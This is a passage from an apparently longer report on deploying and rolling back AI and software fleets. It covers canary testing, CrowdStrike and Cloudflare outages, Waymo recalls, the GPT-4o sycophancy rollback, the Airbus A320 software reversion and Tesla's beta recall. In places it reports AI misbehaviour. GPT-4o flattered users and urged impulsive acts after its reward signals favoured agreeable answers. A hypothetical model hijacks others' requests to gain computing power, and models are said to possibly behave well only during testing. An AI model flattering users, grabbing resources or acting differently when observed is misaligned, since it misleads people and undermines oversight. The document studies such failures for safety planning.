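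The test can also end with a favourable result. Engineers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and stop the test once the data rule out anything larger.

The method for counting events assumes a steady rate, which may not hold during a long canary. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) offers a sequential test that allows the rate to change over time. Netflix gets answers in seconds because so many people press play. A robotaxi company with 150 bus encounters a week could check its results daily without extra false alarms, but it would still have to wait for enough encounters to accumulate.

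### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent new detection rules to computers running Windows, and the computers that loaded them crashed. The company withdrew the rules at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the rules protected only the computers that had not yet loaded them. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

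CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between rules of this type, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules, and the ones used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never had to look it up. One of the new rules required a specific value. When the sensor tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the rule because the checker also assumed there would be 21 values. The company was more confident in the rule because four earlier ones of the same type had worked.

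CrowdStrike already released the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection rules to everyone at once because the rules had to keep up with attackers, and it classed them as configuration data rather than code.

A canary of a handful of machines would almost certainly have caught this fault, because it affected nearly every computer that loaded the file (*p* was close to 1). However, the monitoring would have had to treat missing reports as a warning, since a crashed computer may not be able to report an error.

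CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the rules. The company also corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check for missing values, added tests for every field and hired two outside firms to review its code.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network delivers and protects websites for other companies. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the characteristics of a request that it uses. A program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

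Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions on November 18, 2025, caused the program to list many features twice in the file, which normally held about 60. The software that handled web traffic allowed only 200 features, and it failed when the new file exceeded that limit. Visitors to customers' websites began to see error pages at 11:28 UTC.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but the resulting file reached its whole network within minutes. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to fail as well. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had restored an older one across the network by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

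Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not fail but gave every visitor a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people. A canary that counted only error pages would not have detected this problem. The operator of a machine-learning system also needs to watch for shifts in the model's outputs, such as a sudden jump in the share of visitors with a score of zero.

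### Urgent security repairs

Cloudflare had another outage on December 5, 2025, while protecting customers from a serious security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers were releasing the main repair in stages when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it, so they switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). This change, rather than the staged repair, exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic were affected for about 25 minutes.

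Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged that it had released software updates in stages but not changes to settings, and that instant worldwide changes are rarely necessary. By May 2026 it had extended staged releases, with automatic rollback, to the settings of products that handle customer traffic. If servers receive a file they cannot read, they now keep using the last good one. Some services also send changes to customers on the free plan first. On February 20, 2026, a change made as part of this transition, meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one, led to another outage (Cloudflare, 2026).

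Pressure to release updates quickly has grown because AI tools now find security holes much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys (Kitson, 2026, *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*).

The same month, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a series of outages. According to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade.

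Officials told Congress that the outages were tied to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they were separate events "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Officials also mentioned new AI capabilities and ageing infrastructure (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, wanted companies to share more information about large patches before they take effect.

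The claim that companies had hurried came mainly from outside the government. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security told Reuters that companies were installing emergency patches without extensive testing, according to Kitson. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials. In *Outages keep piling up*, Whittaker (2026) instead blames decades of underinvestment. The two explanations could both be true, since old systems are more likely to break when someone changes them quickly. But an outage after a patch does not prove that anyone skipped a test, and the public evidence does not establish how much haste contributed.

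Whether to stage an urgent repair depends on how fast attackers are moving. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers with a security hole, and attackers break into 50 of them a day. The repair has a 2% chance of crashing every server it reaches, so installing it everywhere at once causes 200 crashes on average. Suppose also that a staged rollout would catch the problem but leave most servers exposed in the meantime, allowing about 50 break-ins a day. If a break-in is as bad as a crash, staging is worthwhile as long as it takes less than four days. If a break-in is ten times as bad, staging must take less than about ten hours to be worthwhile.

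Most repairs are less urgent than this. About 1,300 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had been exploited by late November, according to VulnCheck figures that Kitson cites. Even in an emergency, an operator usually has time for a canary of ten or fifteen minutes. That is too short to find a rare driving error or a slight decline in the quality of a chatbot's answers, but it would have revealed the crashes at CrowdStrike and the error pages at Cloudflare.

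## Choosing between stopping, restricting, rolling back and fixing forward

Some faults get past every stage of a rollout and reach the whole fleet. The operator then has to notice the fault and limit the harm, usually before anyone has written a fix.

### How operators learn of a fault

Automatic measures, such as counts of crashes or failed requests, are the quickest and can raise an alarm within seconds or minutes, but only for problems that someone thought to measure. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous AI models, suggests a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for shutting a model down, so that false alarms don't cause needless shutdowns.

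Field monitoring, in which staff review what the fleet has done, usually takes days or weeks. On September 22, 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that set off again while a school bus's red lights were still on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company identified the cause in October. Staff may also treat a first event as isolated. One Waymo drove past closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing all six events on April 20, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

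Users report obvious faults quickly. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes one such fault, in which a Bay Area couple's car sped through a construction zone with police behind it. But users may need weeks to be sure that a chatbot has become slightly worse, as Claude Code users did.

Reports from outsiders can take minutes or months to reach the developer. In November 2026 a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and the video spread on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Misuse of a chatbot is less visible, and the people responsible have no reason to report it, so the developer may first hear of it from a journalist or a security researcher.

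### When each response fits

Stopping is appropriate when the harm is serious and the operator cannot tell which uses are safe, and it doesn't require knowing the cause. A hosted model can stop between two requests, but a car that stops can block traffic. A malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis frozen in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). On November 18, a Waymo in San Francisco halted in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Stopping a service before the danger arrives is safer, while cars can still finish their trips. Waymo agreed to pause service in San Francisco on November 23, ahead of a storm (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead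 of storm*, 2026).

An operating restriction suits a fault that appears in circumstances the operator can recognise in advance. An operator can easily keep self-driving cars off freeways because every freeway is on the map, but needs a forecast to keep them out of floods. A chatbot's operator can cut the number of requests per hour, switch off tools such as web browsing, or block certain users.

Rolling back suits a fault introduced by an update, if the old version is ready to run and still works with the other layers. It does not help if the fault has been there for years.

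Fixing forward is the only lasting answer when every old version has the fault. It also makes sense when engineers understand the fault well and can repair it about as quickly as they could roll back. However, they may hurry and skip the staged rollout, which is dangerous.

An operator can use several of these responses in turn, for example by restricting the fleet within an hour, rolling back the next day and releasing a repair two weeks later.

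### A rule for rolling back

Suppose the new version causes h_new harmful events a day and the old version h_old. A fix will be ready in t_f days, and a rollback takes t_r days, which is less. Rolling back also has a one-time switching cost, c, which covers disruption, staff time and the improvements that users lose. To compare it with the harm, the operator expresses it as a number of events. The total cost up to the day the fix arrives is then:

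- if the operator keeps the new version: h_new × t_f
- if the operator rolls back: h_new × t_r + h_old × (t_f − t_r) + c

Rolling back is better if the second total is smaller. Subtracting it from the first gives the condition

(h_new − h_old)(t_f − t_r) > c

The left side is the harm avoided per day, multiplied by the number of days the fleet spends on the old version.

Suppose a new version causes four events a day and the old one causes one. A fix would take 12 days, a rollback would take one day, and switching is as bad as 10 events. Rolling back would avoid three events a day for 11 days, or 33 events. That is more than 10, so the operator should roll back. Counting the switch as 10 events, the total is 25 for rolling back and 48 for keeping the new version until it is fixed. If the fix took only four days, rolling back would avoid just nine events, and waiting would be slightly better.

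The answer reverses if the old version is worse. With five events a day on the old version, the left side is −1 × 11 = −11, so rolling back would cause 11 extra events and add the switching cost. A rollback is then unjustified however long the fix takes. The old version's event rate must therefore include events from every fault that later updates repaired, because counting only the newest fault makes the old version seem safer than it was.

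The same calculation applies to other responses. Suppose that stopping the service takes effect immediately and harms users as much as three events a day would. Suppose also that three of the four daily events happen on freeways, and that closing freeways to the fleet harms users as much as half an event a day would.

| Response | Calculation | Total over 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version running | 4 × 12 | 48 |
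| Stop until the fix is ready | 3 × 12 | 36 |
| Roll back | 4 × 1 + 1 × 11 + 10 | 25 |
| Stop for one day, then run the old version | 3 × 1 + 1 × 11 + 10 | 24 |
| Stay off freeways until the fix is ready | (1 + 0.5) × 12 | 18 |

Stopping is better than carrying on whenever a day of continued operation does more harm than a day without service. Here the restriction is best, but only because the fix will arrive fairly soon. If the fix took more than 24 days, a one-day stop followed by a return to the old version would be better, because switching versions causes a one-time loss, while the restriction causes a loss every day.

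### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the harm rates as known, but an operator who has seen four events in one day can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is between about 1.1 and 10.2 a day. A rollback would prevent about one event at the low end of that range and about 100 at the high end. A restriction or a short stop can limit the harm while staff collect better data.

Repair times are uncertain too, and the operator should use the average time rather than the most likely one. Suppose a fix will probably take four days but has a one-in-five chance of taking 30. The average is 9.2 days. In the example above, a four-day fix favours waiting, but the average gives 3 × 8.2 = 24.6, which favours rolling back.

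Operators also learn little about rare catastrophes from event counts. Suppose the new version has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of causing an accident as bad as 5,000 ordinary events. On average, this adds the equivalent of five ordinary events a day, more than all the visible harm, yet the chance of seeing no such accident during the 12 days is almost 99%. The operator therefore has to consider the worst the fault could do, even if nothing serious has happened yet.

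Stopping a service can harm the people who depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in certain industries. They recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A robotaxi passenger may take another car instead, which has its own risks. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds for the trips in question, estimates of the harm from stopping should include the extra crashes of the human drivers who replace the robotaxis.

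The people who benefit from keeping a fleet running may not be the people it puts at risk. Closing freeways to robotaxis makes passengers late, but it protects road workers, who have no say in the decision. An operator that counts only its customers' losses will tend to keep a faulty fleet running too long.

### Planning before an incident

*Deployment corrections* was an early attempt to set out these choices for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. O'Brien and colleagues published it at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2023, when research on the risks of such models focused on testing before release. They argued that some dangers would appear only after release, because users would find new ways to extend a model or because a model might behave well only during testing.

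Their toolkit has five groups of measures:

- restrictions on users, either by blocking some or by admitting only those on an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a maximum number of prompts per hour
- restrictions on features, such as filtering answers or shortening the text a model can take into account
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing a model to destroying it.

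Rollback has no group of its own and appears mainly as a fallback for customers. In one example, a developer finds that someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer restricts the model to safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has solved the problem. It may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it does not know whether they have the same fault.

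The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer lists possible threats, sets the thresholds for acting and decides who may act. During monitoring and analysis, staff separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, they judge the severity, contain the harm and start work on the underlying cause. Recovery and follow-up cover testing the repair, deciding whether to restore the service and finding out why earlier checks missed the problem.

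The main reason to prepare is that withdrawing a model gets harder as more people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Few customers had built anything on either. A company that withdraws an established model may break its customers' products and lose those customers to a rival. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to permit emergency restrictions from the start. They also want exceptions to promises of continuous service, so that a developer does not restore a dangerous model just to avoid a penalty.

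Preparation saves time as well. In one of the paper's invented incidents, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but the problem continues among essential customers, who still have access. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down, as the plan allows.

AI companies have used several of these tools. Before the paper appeared, OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an unreliable detector of AI-written text. It has since withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and Anthropic has combined withdrawal, filtering and a list of approved organisations in handling Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

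It is harder to tell from outside whether companies have also adopted the preparation the paper recommends, such as written thresholds and regular training. A plan for shutting down a model doesn't help while its developer is unsure whether anything is wrong, and the Claude Code decline suggests that detection, at least, was still weak in 2026 for faults that gradually make a product worse.

### Flooded roads

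The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio on April 20, 2026 had detected the water. The road had a speed limit of 40 mph, and on faster roads the software could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered systems produced since March 2022, which suggests that the fault did not come from the latest update. If so, the old version would have been no safer, which would be a reason not to roll back.

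Waymo's same-day restriction kept its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its safety board decided on April 24 to issue a recall. On May 11 NHTSA told the company to amend its report to describe the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

The restriction could work only if Waymo predicted where water would collect. It was evidently not enough, because about two weeks after the recall Waymo suspended its entire service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to Waymos driving into flooded areas.

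In November Waymo was still relying on pauses. In addition to the November 23 pause, it suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain on November 18, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported. The car that blocked a lane in San Francisco that day had stopped for the water, but one car on a city street is weak evidence of how the fleet would behave on a fast road.

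### Freeway construction zones

Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026 because its cars were entering construction zones. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also imposed a restriction. The condition for lifting each restriction was different.

| Start of restriction | Reason | Condition for lifting it | What followed |
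|---|---|---|---|
| April, after a review that began on April 20 | Six cars entered construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo has measures in place to help cars notice and respond to closures | Seven cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area on May 18 |
| May 19 | The Bay Area entries and other events | Waymo has found and addressed the root causes | New software from June 16 to 29, freeway driving again from June 25, and more entries in the autumn |
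| November 11 (California DMV) | Repeated entries despite earlier corrections | Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrections are effective | Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November |

The first condition required Waymo to finish certain work, but not to show that the work had solved the problem. The April measures may have dealt with what went wrong in Phoenix, where cars had missed signs at closed ramps on the way to planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, however, cars drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. According to NHTSA, the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone. Information about planned closures does little to stop a car from entering a closed lane to avoid another hazard. Before lifting the first restriction, Waymo needed evidence that its cars would stay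 out of closed lanes, including in layouts unlike those in Phoenix.

Waymo kept its cars off freeways for 37 days the second time. The company said it did so voluntarily and notified regulators (Quartz, 2026). The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. Slowing the car and giving it more remote help are useful even if it still enters a construction zone, because they make the entry less dangerous. Waymo resumed freeway driving four days before the last cars received the software, which is safe only if cars without it stay off freeways.

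The problem returned in the autumn, when eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 6 the company changed its software to reduce the risk, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Rivers reports that none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

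The date of the last three entries determines whether they count against the software change. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to November 5, the day before the change. November 9 is more likely, because Waymo's filing gives that date and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported on November 17 that the Route 101 entry happened the previous week.

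Even without those three entries, a few days without any would have been weak evidence that the November change had worked. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so if the change had had no effect, three days without an entry would still have been about as likely as not. Being 95% confident that the rate had fallen would take two weeks of normal freeway driving without an entry, and longer in practice, because several cars often make the same mistake at the same place.

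A restriction also prevents the operator from observing whether repaired cars avoid closed freeway lanes, because the cars no longer drive on freeways. KQED describes California's order as covering both testing and ordinary service, so Waymo will have to make much of its case with simulations, closed tracks and freeways in other states. It could replay every recorded entry into a closed lane with the new software, then vary the cones, signs and surrounding traffic. The most informative layouts are those the engineers did not use while developing the repair.

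After that, the company could return its cars to freeways in stages and withdraw them again after a set number of entries. One is a reasonable limit, because a single entry can kill a road worker. Under that limit, Waymo would probably have withdrawn its cars from freeways in October.

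## Going back to an earlier version

A rollback can end a fault before anyone understands its cause, but only if the operator has prepared the earlier version in advance.

### What a rollback needs

An operator can roll back only if it kept the whole old version. For the furniture shop, that means prompt 41 and the weights, harness settings and filter that ran with it. The stored files may no longer run, because they may depend on a tool or a type of chip that the operator no longer uses. Sending the old version a few test requests every week shows whether it still works. For devices with downgrade protection, the operator also needs a signed copy that the devices will accept.

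An operator needs spare servers to restore an old version while still answering users. Suppose a chatbot needs 1,000 servers and has 100 spare, and each server takes 30 minutes to load the old model. The operator loads it onto the spare servers and moves a tenth of the users there, which frees another 100 servers for the next round. The full switch takes ten rounds, or five hours. With 500 spare servers, it takes two rounds, or one hour, but the operator pays for 400 more machines that are usually idle.

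The old version must also read the data the new one wrote correctly. Suppose the shop's new harness records refunds in cents, while the old one used whole euros. After a rollback, the old harness would read 5,000 cents as 5,000 euros. Engineers can avoid this by changing the format in two releases. The first release reads both formats but still writes the old one. The second starts writing the new format, and engineers deploy it only after the first has proved stable. If the second release fails, they can return to the first, which can read both formats.

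A version that worked well in March may work badly in June because roads have changed, a payment company has altered its software, or customers are asking about products that did not exist in March. The operator should test the old version on recent requests. Old faults can return with it, so the operator should also test for each fault that engineers have repaired since its release.

Staff should rehearse the rollback on a small part of the fleet and time it. A rehearsal can reveal an expired password, missing equipment or a step that only one engineer knows. It also gives the operator a realistic time estimate for deciding whether to roll back or wait for a fix.

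### The steps in order

1. Stop the rollout and hold back other updates, so that nothing else changes during the work.
2. Limit the harm immediately, for example by restricting the fleet or changing the system prompt.
3. Choose the version to return to, which is usually the latest one without the fault.
4. Save the logs and a copy of the current data. Staff will need them to find the cause and to trace the people affected.
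5. Give the old version to a canary, and check that the fault has gone and that nothing else has broken.
6. Extend the old version to the rest of the fleet in stages. These can be shorter than for a new release, because users have the fault until the rollback reaches them.
7. Block the faulty version so that no automatic process reinstalls it.
8. Repair what the faulty version left behind, such as wrong entries in a database.

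### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI keeps training the models in ChatGPT after their launch. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During part of this training, the model writes answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

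The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One new reward signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Memory made the problem worse in some conversations, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

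The update did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, and some felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had to choose between the good results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

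OpenAI could also have run a longer trial in which staff read a sample of the conversations. That would have checked the testers' unease better than a trial that measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

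The prompt change was faster because it did not alter the weights, but for the same reason it could not remove what the model had learned. Such a patch can also cause problems if it stays in place after the rollback. An instruction to be less agreeable, written for a model that flatters, might make the older model needlessly blunt, so the operator should test the patch with the older model or remove it.

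OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would sometimes offer an early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline tests and user trials.
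- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI published its list on May 2, about three days after the rollback ended. By then the company was adding the sycophancy tests, but the other items were still promises. Outsiders can check some of them, for instance by looking for known limitations in later release notes. Checking whether OpenAI now listens to uneasy testers is much harder, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself and then brought it back, but that was a separate decision.

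### The Airbus A320, November 2025

The A320 uses conventional flight-control software, not AI, but its manufacturer had to reverse one update on thousands of aircraft owned by other companies. A carmaker might have to do the same.

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancun towards Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, the BEA. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, citing the US investigators' preliminary findings, reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The crew made an emergency landing in Tampa (The National, 2025).

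Airbus (2025) announced on November 28 that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the A320's flight controls needed. It suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributes the weakness to a software update. According to Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), only version L104 on one type of ELAC had the weakness, and none of the earlier versions on the same hardware did. Going back to one of them would therefore remove it.

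The link to the JetBlue flight was possible but unproven when Airbus acted, according to Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025). But in the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus was right not to wait for proof, because hundreds of lives were at risk on a single flight.

The alert affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family in service. Airlines had to return each one from L104 to the previous version, L103+, before its next flight, and EASA made this mandatory the same day. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

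Airbus estimated three hours of labour for each aircraft. Where mechanics could load software directly, they followed these steps:

1. Check the part number of both computers to confirm that they have L104.
2. Open a circuit breaker, secure it and label it.
3. Load L103+ onto the first computer.
4. Check the first computer's software number, then close the breaker.
5. Repeat the work on the second computer, using a second breaker.

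To guard against cyberattacks, a mechanic had to carry a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connect it by cable. At least one major airline had too few data loaders to change dozens of aircraft at once. A rehearsal could have revealed the shortage, although few airlines would plan to update so many aircraft in one weekend.

Some aircraft, generally older ones, could not load the software and needed replacement computers. The first estimates were about 1,000 aircraft, but industry sources soon lowered the number. The National reported at the time that replacing the computers could keep hundreds of aircraft out of service for weeks.

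The A320 parts catalogue could also have delayed the work, because it restricts which computers can replace which. Airbus told mechanics to disregard the restrictions affected by the alert until it could amend them. These restrictions normally prevent mechanics from fitting the wrong part, but in an emergency they can block a return to an older part, much as downgrade protection does.

Airbus also did not know in real time which version each aircraft was running, because airlines reported changes late. Its alert did not list serial numbers. American Airlines first counted about 340 affected aircraft and later reduced the number to 209, according to ch-aviation. Turkish Airlines found that only eight of its 177 Airbus narrowbodies were affected. With a complete version record, the airlines could have started on the right aircraft immediately.

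Most of the work still went quickly. Wizz Air finished by the morning of November 29. AirAsia had allowed 48 hours but finished in 24, with engineers working in five countries, according to Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive* (2025). By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). But the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to December 8.

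About 550 aircraft registered in the United States may have needed the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total. This excludes replacement computers, for which the agency had no price, and the cost of cancelled flights.

### What the A320 gave up

Airbus had developed L104 to make pilots less likely to lose control of an aircraft. An A320 normally limits how steeply it can climb or bank, whatever the pilot does with the controls. After certain failures, the flight computers switch to a backup mode called alternate law, which removes some of these limits. L104 restored part of the lost protection in two ways, according to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024).

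First, L104 limited how far the nose could rise in alternate law while the flaps and slats were retracted. The limit would delay a stall, in which the wings lose lift, if a confused pilot kept pulling back on the stick. Second, the aircraft kept its protections, in a weaker form, if both yaw dampers or both flight augmentation computers failed. Yaw dampers reduce side-to-side swinging. L104 also added a check for abnormally low speed at lift-off and a change to prevent the loss of both ailerons during take-off.

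Aircraft that went back to L103+ lost all of this. The pitch limit matters only after another failure and a prolonged pilot mistake, whereas the JetBlue aircraft dropped its nose during a normal cruise with the autopilot on. Giving up the protection temporarily was therefore reasonable, but it also carried a risk. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) lists loss of control among the three kinds of accident that together account for 68% of fatal airline accidents over the past 20 years.

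The order to stop using L104 covered only certain combinations of software, engines and wings. Some older A320s without the upturned wing tips called sharklets could keep it.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026. Airlines still may not reinstall L104 on the aircraft that had to remove it, but they no longer have to stay on L103+ and can use later Airbus-approved computers that do not have the weakness. The directive also gave airlines seven days from July 22 to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft, since pilots need to know which protections they have.

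### Tesla, October 2021

In an earlier case, Tesla combined a rollback with a restriction and a quick repair. Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, it sent version 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance system. The next morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

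The fault appeared when a car came out of a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips had been in sleep mode. The chips failed to communicate properly, so the neural networks that process video ran irregularly and could calculate a negative speed for another vehicle. The car might then warn the driver or brake for no reason, and if it braked, a driver behind might not stop in time.

Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. In the others, it turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, reverted the software to the nearest available version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault, found its cause and written a fix. They tested the fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, then turned the two safety features back on in cars that had installed it.

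The repair was already reaching cars when Tesla decided on Tuesday to file a recall. By October 29 only 17 cars still needed it, and by November 12 none did. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The recall covered 11,728 cars, all of which had the fault, but Tesla received only 39 reports that might relate to it, or about one for every 300 cars. If Tesla had started with 100 cars, it would have had a 72% chance of receiving no reports in the same time (0.9967¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72). Checking the cars' own data for unexpected braking would have been better than waiting for drivers to complain.

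### Speed, reach and cost

| | GPT-4o | Airbus A320 | Tesla beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About two days after the rollout finished | 29 days after the JetBlue event | Less than a day after release |
| Time to reverse | About 24 hours, after a prompt change the night before | One to three days for most aircraft | Hours to revert or switch features off; corrected version the next day |
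| Reach | A service with 500 million weekly users | About 6,000 aircraft | 11,728 cars |
| Main cost of the response | Loss of the update's improvements | Labour, new computers, cancelled flights and lost protections | Some cars without emergency braking for about a day |

Each aircraft needed a mechanic with a cable, but airlines updated most of them within three days because many crews could work at the same time. Finding a suspected cause and deciding to act took nearly ten times as long. For rare faults like this one, faster diagnosis would save more time than faster updating.

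Tesla and OpenAI had more evidence sooner because their faults appeared often. OpenAI also had the easiest fleet to reach, but its users had the faulty model for several days. Tesla had sent its update only to volunteer testers, which exposed far fewer customers.

The harm a chatbot does is harder to measure than an airline's cancelled flights, because nobody can easily count the people who took its bad advice over a weekend. An operator that weighs only what it can measure may therefore roll back a chatbot too late.

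### Advice that people have already followed

A rollback changes what a fleet does next but does not undo what the faulty version has already done. For example, if someone resigned on Saturday because GPT-4o had praised the idea, restoring the older version on Tuesday would not get them their job back, even though that version might have advised them to wait.

The faulty version's replies can also influence the older version after a rollback. A chatbot reads the earlier part of a conversation before it answers, so if a user continues a chat in which the faulty version flattered them, the older version will read that flattery and may imitate it. Notes in the system's memory can have the same effect. An operator could start a fresh conversation after a rollback or add a warning to the old one.

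Whether to contact people individually depends on the harm. If a faulty version stated the wrong dose for a medicine, the operator should search its logs and warn everyone who received that answer. Flattery is harder to search for, so a public explanation may be the best available remedy, although users who never read it may go on trusting the flattering advice.

### Actions that agents have taken

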